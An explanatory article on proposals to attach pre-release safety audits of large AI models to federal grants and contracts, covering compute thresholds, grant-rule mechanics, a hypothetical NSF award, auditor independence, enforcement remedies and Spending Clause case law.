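# Federal funding conditions that require audits before large AI models are released

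## The proposal and the terms it rests on

The United States government funds much research that others carry out, and it attaches terms to the money. A university that accepts a federal grant, for example, agrees to account for its spending and to follow federal rules on experiments with human subjects. These terms are called grant conditions, and a recipient must meet them to receive and keep the money. In recent years a few legal and policy researchers have proposed using federal money in the same way to govern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A developer that took the money would have to follow set practices while training its models and let outside experts examine a large model before making it available to anyone else. No federal agency has imposed such a condition on large AI models.

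### The memorandum of July 2024

The proposal in this form comes from the Institute for Law and AI, which researches the legal side of AI policy. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of a national AI licensing system the executive branch could build under existing statutes. The full system, as the paper defines it, would track and license the chips needed for frontier models, as well as the creation and spread of the models themselves. The paper concludes that existing law could not deliver this system, and it surveys the powers that are available, ranked by likely usefulness.

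Funding conditions come fourth in the ranking, behind the Defense Production Act (a Korean War statute that lets the President direct industry for national defense), export controls and emergency powers. Bullock and colleagues rated them "reasonably likely" to get some use for this purpose, a modest endorsement in a survey that deliberately included powers they did not expect any government to use.

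Under the proposal, a grant or contract would specify best practices for training, and a developer that accepted the money would have to follow them when building frontier models. The terms would also set a procedure for certifying that a model is safe to release publicly, such as an audit by third-party or government experts. Without this certificate, the developer could not release any model produced by a sufficiently large training run (the computation that uses data to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour). Another term could require recipients to report every purchase or sale of the relevant chips to a government office.

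Bullock and colleagues spent only a few sentences on the proposal. They did not say how large a model must be to count as "sufficiently large," which training practices they had in mind, who would accredit the auditors, or what would make a model fail the audit.

The wording does make clear that the duties would fall on the developer as a whole and cover any large model it built, whether or not federal money had paid for that model. A company with a small federal grant for chemistry software would have to submit its flagship chatbot for audit. A condition that applied only to the funded project would be far milder and cover far fewer models.

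Bullock and colleagues raised the main reservation themselves, writing that a developer could get around the regime "by simply forgoing federal funding". Grant conditions bind only companies that accept the money, so a company that turns it down can release models without meeting them. As a partial remedy, they suggested that the terms could forbid grantees and contractors from doing business with companies that do not follow the same rules. A developer that had never applied for a grant might then lose universities and defense firms as customers. They called this remedy "novel and aggressive" and predicted that it would probably survive in court, but cited no case to support the prediction.

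### Earlier versions of the idea

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comment on national priorities for AI. Two research organisations responded that July with overlapping plans for frontier models.

One answer came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) wanted developers to assess risks before training and again before deployment, weigh the dangers of different ways of releasing a model, maintain an independent internal audit function, and secure their systems against theft. AI and cloud computing companies would have to adopt these practices for frontier models as a condition of government contracts. Fist and colleagues saw this as a middle ground between voluntary and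 mandatory standards. They reasoned that the government would be a large customer and that leading developers would want its business. The recommendation does not cover grants, where the government is not a customer. For stronger measures, they asked Congress to create a regulator with power to license frontier models.

The other answer came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) argued that the government should require developers to have external experts scrutinise frontier models and to report training runs above a certain size. Under their principle of "more compute, more responsibility", companies that wanted more computing power would face more review. They were unsure whether the next generation of models would warrant a licence. The submission relies on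 regulation for all of this and does not mention funding conditions.

The agreement between the two submissions is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Fist and Anderljung both helped write.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, came closer to the grant version. Its *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) recommended that the government require suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance and assurance practices, but only for AI "used in connection with the contract or grant". It treated certification before release separately, as something for regulators to consider for certain high-risk systems, and warned that the auditing field might still be too immature for compulsory audits of all such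 systems. Four months later, Bullock and colleagues combined the two by proposing funding terms that require a certificate for every large model the recipient builds.

### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

CNAS wrote about contracts, and NTIA wrote about both contracts and grants. The difference between contracts and grants has legal consequences. Congress distinguished them in 1978, and the distinction is now codified in the United States Code chapter *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021).

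An agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the direct benefit or use of the government. If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys chatbot access for its staff, it signs a contract.

A federal agency must use a grant agreement when it mainly wants to transfer "a thing of value" to someone else for a public purpose that federal law authorises, and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. An award to a university laboratory for research on how language models reason would normally be a grant. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but the agency expects to be substantially involved. For instance, government scientists might help design the experiments, or decide with the laboratory whether to go on to the next stage.

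According to the chapter's revision notes, "a thing of value" includes property and services as well as money, so a grant agreement could presumably provide free time on a government supercomputer and attach conditions to it. An agreement that provides only a loan, a loan guarantee or a subsidy does not meet the chapter's definition of a grant or cooperative agreement.

A release audit could also affect whether an award is a grant or a cooperative agreement. If federal employees examined a model and decided whether the recipient could release it, the agency would arguably be substantially involved in the funded work, and the award would look more like a cooperative agreement. Using an independent auditor would make it easier to keep the award a grant. The chapter does not define "substantial", so an agency would have some discretion over which kind of award to use.

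Contracts have a practical advantage because they fall under a single rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It already requires agencies to insert standard clauses into whole classes of purchases. Bullock and colleagues gave the example of contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners, which must include reporting duties on ozone-depleting chemicals. An amendment could add an AI safety clause to contracts in the same way. They also thought the President's power to order such a clause was clearer for contracts than for grants.

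### Hosted release and open-weight release

Release means making a model available outside its developer. In a hosted release, such as ChatGPT, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface. They receive its answers but not its weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights as files, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, copy and alter the model.

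A developer that hosts its model keeps some control after release. As Fist and colleagues pointed out, it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and restrict access if a dangerous ability is discovered later. It can also stop users from removing the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). The developer loses these options once the weights can be downloaded. Fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, and it can bring out previously unseen dangerous abilities. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that open release helps outside researchers evaluate models and spreads influence over AI beyond the big companies, but they stressed that nobody can reverse the decision when a serious problem emerges.

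The timing of an audit matters much more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If an auditor finds a fault a month after launch, the developer can still repair or withdraw a hosted model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A condition could reasonably require more before an open release than before a hosted one, although the memorandum doesn't distinguish between them.

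An agency would also have to decide when release begins. Developers often test a model with a small group of trusted users first, and some let paid crowdworkers rate its answers during training. Fist and colleagues noted that "model deployment" has no clear definition in many settings, and that weights can leave a company through theft or a leak. They therefore wanted licences to cover development as well. The Institute for Law and AI's scheme would have to rely on its prescribed training practices to cover development, since a bar on release does not affect a model that its developer keeps in-house.

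### Training compute as the measure of size

A rule about "sufficiently large" training runs needs a unit. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. For the most common design of language model there is a simple approximation, which the European Commission (2025) gives in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

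C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, essentially its weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula.

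Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Another way to get the figure is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. With 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the run above would take about 15 days. An auditor with access to the computing logs could therefore check a developer's claim about its model's size. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which for this model means anything from about 4.4 to 8.2 × 10^24 operations.

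Governments have set compute thresholds for large models at either 10^25 or 10^26 training operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on training, security and safety tests for models above 10^26. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers in effect since January 2026, also uses 10^26 (*National Law Review*, 2026). Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

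The example model falls below both thresholds. With its 70 billion parameters, it would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and about 240 trillion to reach the American one. Even a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold in the Californian definition. A grant condition that used the American figure would leave out some very large models.

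None of these three measures requires an independent audit before release. California's legislators considered an audit requirement for SB 53 and dropped it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The funding proposal would attach a much heavier duty to a threshold that governments have used for reporting and risk management, so errors in the threshold would have more serious consequences.

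A compute threshold will produce errors, because the amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. Fist and colleagues accepted compute as the measure because they had nothing better. They wrote that nobody could reliably predict from a model's design whether it would have dangerous abilities, whereas a developer knows the planned compute before training starts. Models trained with more compute have also historically had broader and deeper abilities. But training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of danger, and more dangerous models will gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

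The threshold also becomes outdated as chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, because ordinary models then exceed a level that only a few exceptional ones once reached. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

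The rules for counting compute leave another gap when a developer uses distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. The new model can pick up much of the older one's ability at a fraction of the cost, but the European Commission does not require developers to count the compute that went into the older model. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) include a related concern that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

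Fist and colleagues proposed keeping the threshold adjustable and judging each model above it by its own risk assessment and tests. Compute would then decide only which models go to the auditor. The threshold would still miss a small but dangerous model, so an agency worried about such models would need a second trigger for audits, such as the subject of the funded research or the results of an early test.

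## How a grant condition would work, from funding notice to model release

An agency imposing this condition would have to fit it into the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for federal grants at Title 2, Part 200 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) maintains these rules, which cover a grant from the first public announcement to the recovery of misspent money. OMB wrote them mainly to control how recipients spend federal funds, so they are of little use in deciding whether an AI model is fit for release.

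The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern an award, with the program's authorising statute first, then federal regulations, including the Uniform Guidance, and then agency guidance and the terms of individual awards. The statute or a regulation would therefore override an audit clause that contradicted it.

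The current text dates from 2024. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) proposed a rewrite in May that would change several steps of the process, but Congress has barred OMB from completing it until after December 11.

### An invented award

Suppose the National Science Foundation (NSF) awards $30 million over three years to three universities that want to train a language model for scientific research and publish its weights. One university signs the agreement with NSF and passes part of the money to the other two. Their model is the one from the compute calculation above, with 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

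The final training run takes about 15 days on 10,000 chips, or roughly 3.5 million chip-hours. If the universities rent the chips at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $9 million. The rest of the award pays for staff, data, smaller experiments and the audit.

### From the funding notice to the signed award

The universities would first learn of the condition from a notice of funding opportunity, the public document announcing an agency's grant competition and its rules. Under section 200.204 of the Guidance, the notice must normally stay open for at least 30 days. It should state what triggers an audit, who can perform one and who pays, since applicants have to budget for the audit. An audit that cost $1 million and took six weeks would change the budget and timetable of this project.

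OMB's rewrite would forbid agencies to make applicants hire technical or legal consultants just to complete an application. NSF might then violate that rule if it required applicants to submit a full audit plan with an auditor already under contract. It could instead ask for a short outline in the application and the full plan after choosing the winner.

The agency then reviews the merit of each proposal (section 200.205) and the risk that each applicant poses (section 200.206), mostly the risk that the project might fail or that someone might misuse the money. Agency staff look at the applicant's finances, management systems, past performance and audit findings. They also consider whether it can meet the award's requirements, so NSF could ask whether the universities have people who can test for dangerous abilities and a secure place to keep the weights. NSF would have to describe these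 criteria in the funding notice.

The Guidance also lets an agency attach "specific conditions" to an award, such as extra reports or prior approval for certain steps. These conditions fit an audit requirement badly because a university with sound finances and a spotless record could still train a dangerous model. *Specific conditions*, the 2024 text of section 200.208, ties them to the recipient's risk review, its record of compliance, its ability to meet performance goals and its finances. The Energy Department's rules, in eCFR's *Special award conditions*, likewise cover recipients that broke the terms of an earlier award.

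The rewrite would allow specific conditions for a whole program, but only if the agency finds elevated risks in its administration, oversight or monitoring of spending. Danger to the public from the funded work is not one of the permitted reasons.

NSF would do better to make the audit part of the program's design and put it in the standard terms of every award in the competition. It would need a basis in statute, because OMB accepts that agencies generally need one for substantive conditions. It would also need to include the audit from the start, because under the rewrite an agency could later add a specific condition on one of the listed grounds but would need the recipient's agreement for any other addition. If outside researchers discovered in the second year that similar models could help someone make a pathogen, NSF could not simply add an audit to this award.

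### What triggers an audit, and for which models

The universities' duties depend heavily on how NSF defines the audit trigger. If NSF adopts the European compute threshold of 10^25 operations, their model needs no audit. A threshold of 10^24 would require audits of their model and many less capable ones.

A capability trigger would require an audit only if the model reached a set score on a test of, say, virology or computer intrusion. This ties the audit more closely to the actual danger. But somebody has to test every model to find out which ones need an audit, and a developer that runs its own test has a reason not to try very hard. The universities also would not know whether they needed an audit until they had spent most of the computing budget.

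If publishing the weights triggers the audit requirement, the universities need an audit because they plan an open release. This rule is easy to apply, and it covers the releases that nobody can undo. But it would also cover every small model that a doctoral student wants to post online, so it needs a minimum model size.

NSF would also have to decide whether the condition covers only the funded model or every model the recipients train. Two 2026 proposals on other subjects differ in this respect. EducationCounsel's *Overview FAQs of OMBs Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) explains that OMB's proposed regulations generally cover only federally funded conduct, while a separate General Services Administration proposal would also restrict what recipients do outside their funded programs.

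| Trigger | Condition covers the funded model | Condition covers every model the universities train |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | No audit | No audit unless a university trains a much larger model with other money |
| Set score on a danger test | Tests during training, and an audit if the model reaches the score | The same tests for every model, whoever paid for it |
| Publication of weights | Audit before release | Audit before each publication, down to any minimum size |

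Even the narrow version needs a careful definition of "funded". NSF might pay for the staff and the data while a donor pays for the computers. If the condition covered only models trained on computers that NSF had paid for, the universities could avoid it by charging the computers to another funder. The condition should cover any model to which the award contributed staff, data or computing.

The broad version would close that gap, but it runs into constitutional limits on conditions that apply to unfunded speech. It would also be hard to enforce, because NSF receives budgets and progress reports for the project it funds but doesn't routinely receive information about a model that another department trains with private money.

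If NSF chooses the narrow scope and requires an audit before the open release of any funded model above 10^24 operations, the 70-billion-parameter model will need a certificate.

### Training under the award

Before the expensive run begins, the universities send NSF a training plan. It lists the planned size of the model, the number of tokens, the sources of the training text, the material they will filter out, and the people who will have access to the weights. It also lists the tests they will run and the scores at which they will stop. NSF can require that it approve the plan before the universities go ahead. The Guidance already gives "withholding authority to proceed to the next phase" as an example of a specific condition, and a standard award term could work the same way.

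Ordinary progress reports would be too slow for a training run that lasts 15 days. Unless a specific condition applies, the Guidance generally lets agencies ask for performance reports no more often than quarterly. The universities would instead have to test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If they saved checkpoints after 5 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, they would run the tests on about the fifth and tenth days.

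Stopping the run for each test could cost $600,000 a day if ten thousand chips sat idle at $2.50 an hour each. It makes more sense to let training continue while the auditor examines a copy, and to stop only if the copy reaches one of the agreed scores. The auditor could compare the cloud company's bills with the compute that the universities reported, which would expose a large unreported run.

OMB's rewrite would also let an agency suspend all or part of an award for up to 90 days if it decided that doing so was in the agency's interest. Leaving the reserved chips idle for 90 days would cost $54 million, more than the whole grant, so the universities would have to give up their reservation and hope to get another later.

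### What the auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what an audit of a leading AI company should involve. The auditor would check the company's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

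Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, and good test results are worth less if the weights are poorly secured. Auditors would need access to the model's internals, its training processes, the company's staff, and its records on governance and how it allocates computing power.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence their findings deserve:

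- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more widely at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
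- AAL-3 takes still less on trust and covers more of the company's systems and processes. They did not consider it feasible yet.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either.

NSF could therefore require AAL-1 or AAL-2, but neither would rule out that the developer had deceived the auditor. At AAL-1, the auditor would test the finished model and largely accept the universities' account of how they trained it. At AAL-2, the auditor would check more of that account against computing logs and internal records, and look at who had the authority to stop the training run.

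NSF would need to narrow the framework somewhat for this award. Brundage and colleagues wrote it for frontier developers and count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The universities' model probably wouldn't qualify. Auditing three entire universities would also be unreasonable, so NSF would have to define the "organisation" as the project team and the computers it uses.

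#### Following the plan and being safe

An auditor can confirm that the universities followed their plan without establishing that the model is safe. Suppose the plan includes 200 questions on laboratory work with viruses, and the universities promise to stop if the model answers more than 60% correctly. The auditor confirms that the team tested the right checkpoint and that the model scored 52%. The universities have kept their promise, but the questions may not cover the knowledge most useful to an attacker. Someone could also fine-tune the published weights on virology papers and get a much higher score.

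The auditor would have to choose some of the tests in order to say something about the model itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company picked. For an open-weight model, the auditor should also remove its safeguards and fine-tune it, since users can do both. Even then, a careful auditor would report only that a team with a certain budget and amount of time had failed to get dangerous help from the model, because a better-funded team might succeed.

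A harmless model could fail an audit of procedure because its developers kept poor records. NSF would have to decide whether poor records alone justify blocking the release.

#### Choosing and paying the auditor

The simplest arrangement is for the universities to choose an auditor and pay it from their grant. The auditor then has a reason to please them, because they may hire it again for another model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. NSF could keep the $1 million out of the universities' budget, choose the auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor directly. Experiments in other industries give some evidence of how much difference this would make.

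Someone has to decide which auditors go on an approved list. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program for auditors and a separate body to oversee them, which could revoke their accreditation. Until these exist, NSF would have to judge the auditors itself, and it may not have the staff.

### The certificate and the release

The auditor's report goes to whoever decides whether to issue the certificate, the formal finding that the model meets the criteria for release. That could be the auditor, NSF, or another public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. If the auditor decides, a private organisation can block a university's publication. NSF has more control over a difficult judgement if it makes the decision itself, but it also becomes more involved in the project and is responsible for any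 approval.

The decision also needs a deadline. Without one, an agency could stop a release by doing nothing. The award might allow six weeks for the audit and another two for the decision. It would also have to state what happens if NSF misses the deadline. Automatic approval would protect the universities from delay, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model just because NSF was late. For an open-weight model, it would be safer to keep the block in place and send the case to a more senior official.

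The universities would want a way to challenge a refusal, and the Guidance offers them little. Section 200.342 lets recipients object when an agency starts to penalise them for noncompliance, but it would not clearly apply when a model fails an audit even though its developer obeyed every rule. The award should therefore include its own appeal process, preferably run by people who did not make the first decision. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, without being able to influence its conclusions.

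NSF could grant partial or conditional approval. It could let the universities host the model but not publish the weights, or let them publish the weights once they have removed certain material from the training data and retrained the model. A second full run would cost another $9 million, so the parties should agree in advance who would pay for it.

The certificate should identify the exact file that the auditor tested. The usual method is to include a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from the file and changes if any number in the file is altered. Anyone who downloads the weights can compute the hash and compare it with the one on the certificate. If the universities fine-tune the model after the audit, the hash will no longer match and they will have to go back to the auditor.

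NSF would have to handle the audit report carefully because, under the Guidance, records that a recipient gives to an agency are generally subject to freedom of information requests, with some exemptions. A report that explains how to get dangerous instructions from a model should not become public this way. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a redacted version and sending the full report to the developer's leadership and sometimes to regulators.

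Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically if the assumptions behind them stop being true after release. The developer of a hosted model could then have to restrict access until a new audit. Once the universities have published the weights, a lapsed certificate does not affect the copies on other people's computers. The award could still require the universities to collect reports of misuse, warn NSF about newly discovered abilities and get a new certificate for the next version. If they publish the model six months before the award ends, these duties may last only six months unless the terms extend them.

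### Subrecipients and suppliers

Under the Guidance, the university that signed the agreement is a pass-through entity because it passes federal money to the other two, which are subrecipients. The same terms apply to their share of the work, which grant lawyers call flow-down. The signing university would have to monitor the subrecipients and could face penalties if either published the weights early.

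The cloud company that rents out the chips is a contractor selling an ordinary commercial service, so the terms of the grant do not automatically bind it. If NSF wants the auditor to see the computing logs, it has to require the universities to write that access into the rental contract. Any grant terms meant to bind a training data supplier or the auditor must likewise be written into their contracts.

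The distinction between subrecipients and contractors matters if a recipient tries to move the model to another organisation. For example, the universities might set up a foundation, transfer the project to it, and let it publish the weights. OMB's rewrite would require recipients to treat a transfer of federal funds to a related organisation as either a subaward or a contract, which would make the arrangement visible to NSF. This requirement would not cover a transfer of the weights alone, so the award should also bar the universities from giving the weights to anyone who has not accepted the release terms.

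The Guidance already has one condition aimed at suppliers, Section 200.216, which bars recipients from spending federal loan or grant money on certain telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies. An AI version could bar them from buying model access or computing from companies that refuse audits. But the Huawei rule rests on an act of Congress and covers only purchases made with that federal money. Bullock and colleagues' remedy would go considerably further by having grantees refuse all business with noncompliant companies.

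### What happens if a recipient breaks the condition

If the universities publish the weights without a certificate, Section 200.339 allows NSF to impose specific conditions, though neither these nor the heavier penalties can undo the release. If the conditions cannot fix the problem, NSF can withhold payments, refuse to cover certain costs, suspend or end the award, hold back further money for the project, or start proceedings to exclude the universities from federal funding.

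NSF can withhold only money it hasn't yet paid. If the universities publish in the last month and have already drawn $29.5 million, NSF can withhold only $500,000. It could reduce this problem by reimbursing costs after the work is done, or by holding back a large final payment until the certificate arrives. One form of the second approach is a fixed amount award, which pays a set sum whatever the work costs. OMB's rewrite would abolish these awards unless a statute authorises them.

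NSF can also recover money it has already paid by "disallowing" costs, which means deciding that the grant should not have covered them. The Guidance permits this for all or part of the activity associated with the noncompliance. The two sides could disagree about whether that activity is only uploading the weights, which costs almost nothing, or also the training run, which cost $9 million. The award could settle this by stating that the grant covers the final run only if the universities obey the release terms. NSF can still disallow costs for a time after the award has closed.

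If NSF terminates the award halfway through the project, the universities lose the rest of the money but may keep a partly trained model. They could finish it with private funds and argue that the release terms ended with the grant. To prevent this, the terms would have to remain in force after termination for any model the award helped produce.

Debarment is much harsher. It excludes an organisation from grants and contracts across the federal government, and an agency can suspend the organisation while it investigates. A debarred university could lose federal money for its hospital, its physics laboratories and everything else. The threat is frightening but not very credible, because an official would have to endanger unrelated work such as cancer research to punish a breach involving a language model, and agencies rarely withhold grants even for smaller breaches. A company with large defense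 contracts would have more reason to worry, while one with no federal business would be barely affected.

#### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against defrauding the government. It makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can bring a case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

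Suppose the universities skip the virology test to save time, report that they ran it, and ask NSF for the next payment. If the test mattered to NSF's decision to pay, the request could be a false claim. A court that treated the $9 million run as the loss could order them to pay $27 million. A research assistant who had seen the test logs could start the case, even if NSF hadn't noticed anything.

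The Act punishes lies told to get money, so it would not cover every breach of the condition. A university makes no false claim if it fails an audit and admits it. If a university openly publishes a model without a certificate after collecting its last payment, it has broken the terms of the award, but it would be hard to show that it lied to get the money. The Act is also weak against a company with a small grant and a valuable unfunded model. Damages of three times a $200,000 grant would be $600,000, which a large AI company could treat as a minor expense.

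Section 200.113 already requires recipients to report credible evidence of False Claims Act violations connected with their award. Under OMB's rewrite, an agency's inspector general would have to pass these reports to federal prosecutors in Washington within ten days. The rewrite would also confirm that agencies may cooperate with private parties who sue over a recipient's failure to follow its award terms, but it would not create a new right to sue.

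### Executive Order 14332 and the proposed rewrite

The rewrite stems from Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which President Trump issued on August 7, 2025. The order requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants, where the agency chooses who gets the money. It also directs OMB to make these grants easier to end, with exceptions that include awards under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories.

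Under OMB's proposal, appointees would check before each award that the project was consistent with the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Where applicable, the award would also have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Scientists could still advise on proposals, but appointees could not routinely defer to them. An administration that wanted AI audits could use this review to favour applicants who agreed to them, and the next administration could use the same review to reject those applicants. Agencies would also have to check their own requirements periodically for unnecessary ones, and an expensive audit would be an obvious candidate for removal.

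The current Guidance already lets an agency end an award, where the law allows, if the award no longer serves the program's goals or the agency's priorities. The Congressional Research Service reports that the second Trump administration has terminated billions of dollars' worth of grants, often because they did not match its policies. The rewrite would let an agency end an award whenever it found that doing so was in its interest, and the agency would have to offer an appeal only if it alleged noncompliance.

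NSF could then threaten to terminate the universities' grants without proving that they had broken the audit condition. But the universities would also know that they could lose their money even after obeying every term. That risk would give developers with other sources of funding less reason to accept a grant, and those who refused it would not have to undergo the audit.

Another proposed change could make a government-wide audit condition easier to introduce. The Guidance is currently labeled "guidance, not regulation", which has caused confusion about how agencies should adopt OMB's amendments. The rewrite would give the text regulatory force. After public notice and comment, later amendments would apply on the same date at all participating agencies, which OMB says include NSF and the Departments of Energy, Commerce and Defense. If OMB had the legal authority to require AI audits, it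 could write the condition once instead of persuading each agency to adopt it.

OMB planned to finish the rewrite by October 1, 2026. OMB received almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then passed a temporary spending law that bars OMB from issuing this rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reported that the Senate vote was 90 to 6 and the House vote was 370 to 48, and that President Trump signed the law on September 2.

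Agencies have meanwhile responded differently to OMB's proposed grants rule. The American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* reported that NSF had read thousands of public comments and then removed from its own draft guidance the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal, while other agencies were still writing parts of the proposal into their policies. On December 7, McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026) still described the rewrite as a proposal. Shortly before the deadline, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* noted that Congress had not yet agreed on a new spending law. If the block expires without a replacement, OMB can finish the rule.

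## Who has the legal power to impose the condition

The Constitution gives Congress, not the President, the power to spend federal money, which is why Congress could freeze OMB's grant rule. An audit condition would therefore have its firmest legal basis in an act of Congress. An agency could also try to impose one under a statute that already lets it make grants, or the President could order agencies to do so. Courts have ruled on all three routes in disputes over other funding conditions, including ones on drinking ages and vaccines.

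### An act of Congress

The Spending Clause lets Congress spend for the "general welfare", and Congress can use grants to get results it might lack the power to order directly. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Transportation Department to withhold 5% of highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued and lost 7–2.

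The Supreme Court set four requirements in *Dole*. The spending must serve the general welfare, and judges largely defer to Congress on whether it does. Congress must state the condition clearly, so that recipients know what they are accepting. The condition must relate to the federal interest in the program that provides the money. The condition also must not lead the recipient to do something the Constitution forbids. The Court added that financial pressure could in theory become compulsion, but it thought the threat of losing 5% of highway money was only mild encouragement.

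An audit condition on the hypothetical NSF award would probably meet these requirements, because NSF would be paying for the 70-billion-parameter model and the audit would address that model's dangers. The Institute for Law and AI's version is harder to defend because it covers every large model the recipient builds. Under that version, a grant for chemistry software could require an audit of an unrelated chatbot, and a court could easily question the connection.

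Justice O'Connor, dissenting in *Dole*, would have allowed only conditions on how the recipient spends the money, which would rule out the broad version of the audit condition. The majority's looser test might allow it, especially if the recipient is a company. Congress can probably use its power over interstate commerce to require audits of commercial AI models directly, so it would not be using the grant to escape a limit on its other powers.

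#### Clear notice

The rule that Congress must state its conditions clearly comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities had sued under a federal funding act whose "bill of rights" promised treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Supreme Court compared a federal grant to a contract, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms. It decided that the bill of rights expressed a preference and did not bind Pennsylvania.

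A statute that required grantees to have "sufficiently large" models certified as "safe" would face the same objection. Congress would do better to state the compute threshold, the event that triggers the audit and the consequences of failing it. It could leave some details to an agency, since the Court accepted in *Bennett v. Kentucky Department of Education* (1985) that Congress cannot settle every ambiguity in advance.

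How much Congress could leave to the agency is uncertain. The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 barred states from using pandemic aid to offset tax cuts "directly or indirectly". In *West Virginia v. Department of the Treasury* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, found this condition too vague and held that the Treasury could not fix it with a clearer regulation. If other courts followed that ruling, Congress could not tell NSF to "require appropriate audits" of state universities and leave the rest to the agency.

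#### Coercion

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found a funding condition coercive for the first time, with seven justices agreeing. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. A state that refused the expansion could have lost all its existing federal Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of an average state's total budget. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. The Court barred the federal government from taking existing Medicaid funds away from states that declined the expansion.

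An audit condition on one $30 million award would fall far short of coercing a state. Even a law that put all of a state's university research grants at risk might not come close to coercion. If a state with a $50 billion budget received $500 million in such grants, they would equal 1% of its budget, which is much closer to the share at stake in *Dole* than in the Medicaid case.

#### Which recipients can use these limits

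The coercion limit protects states because the Constitution treats them as governments with their own authority. A state university could try to invoke it as part of the state, but a private university or company could not, however much it depended on federal money.

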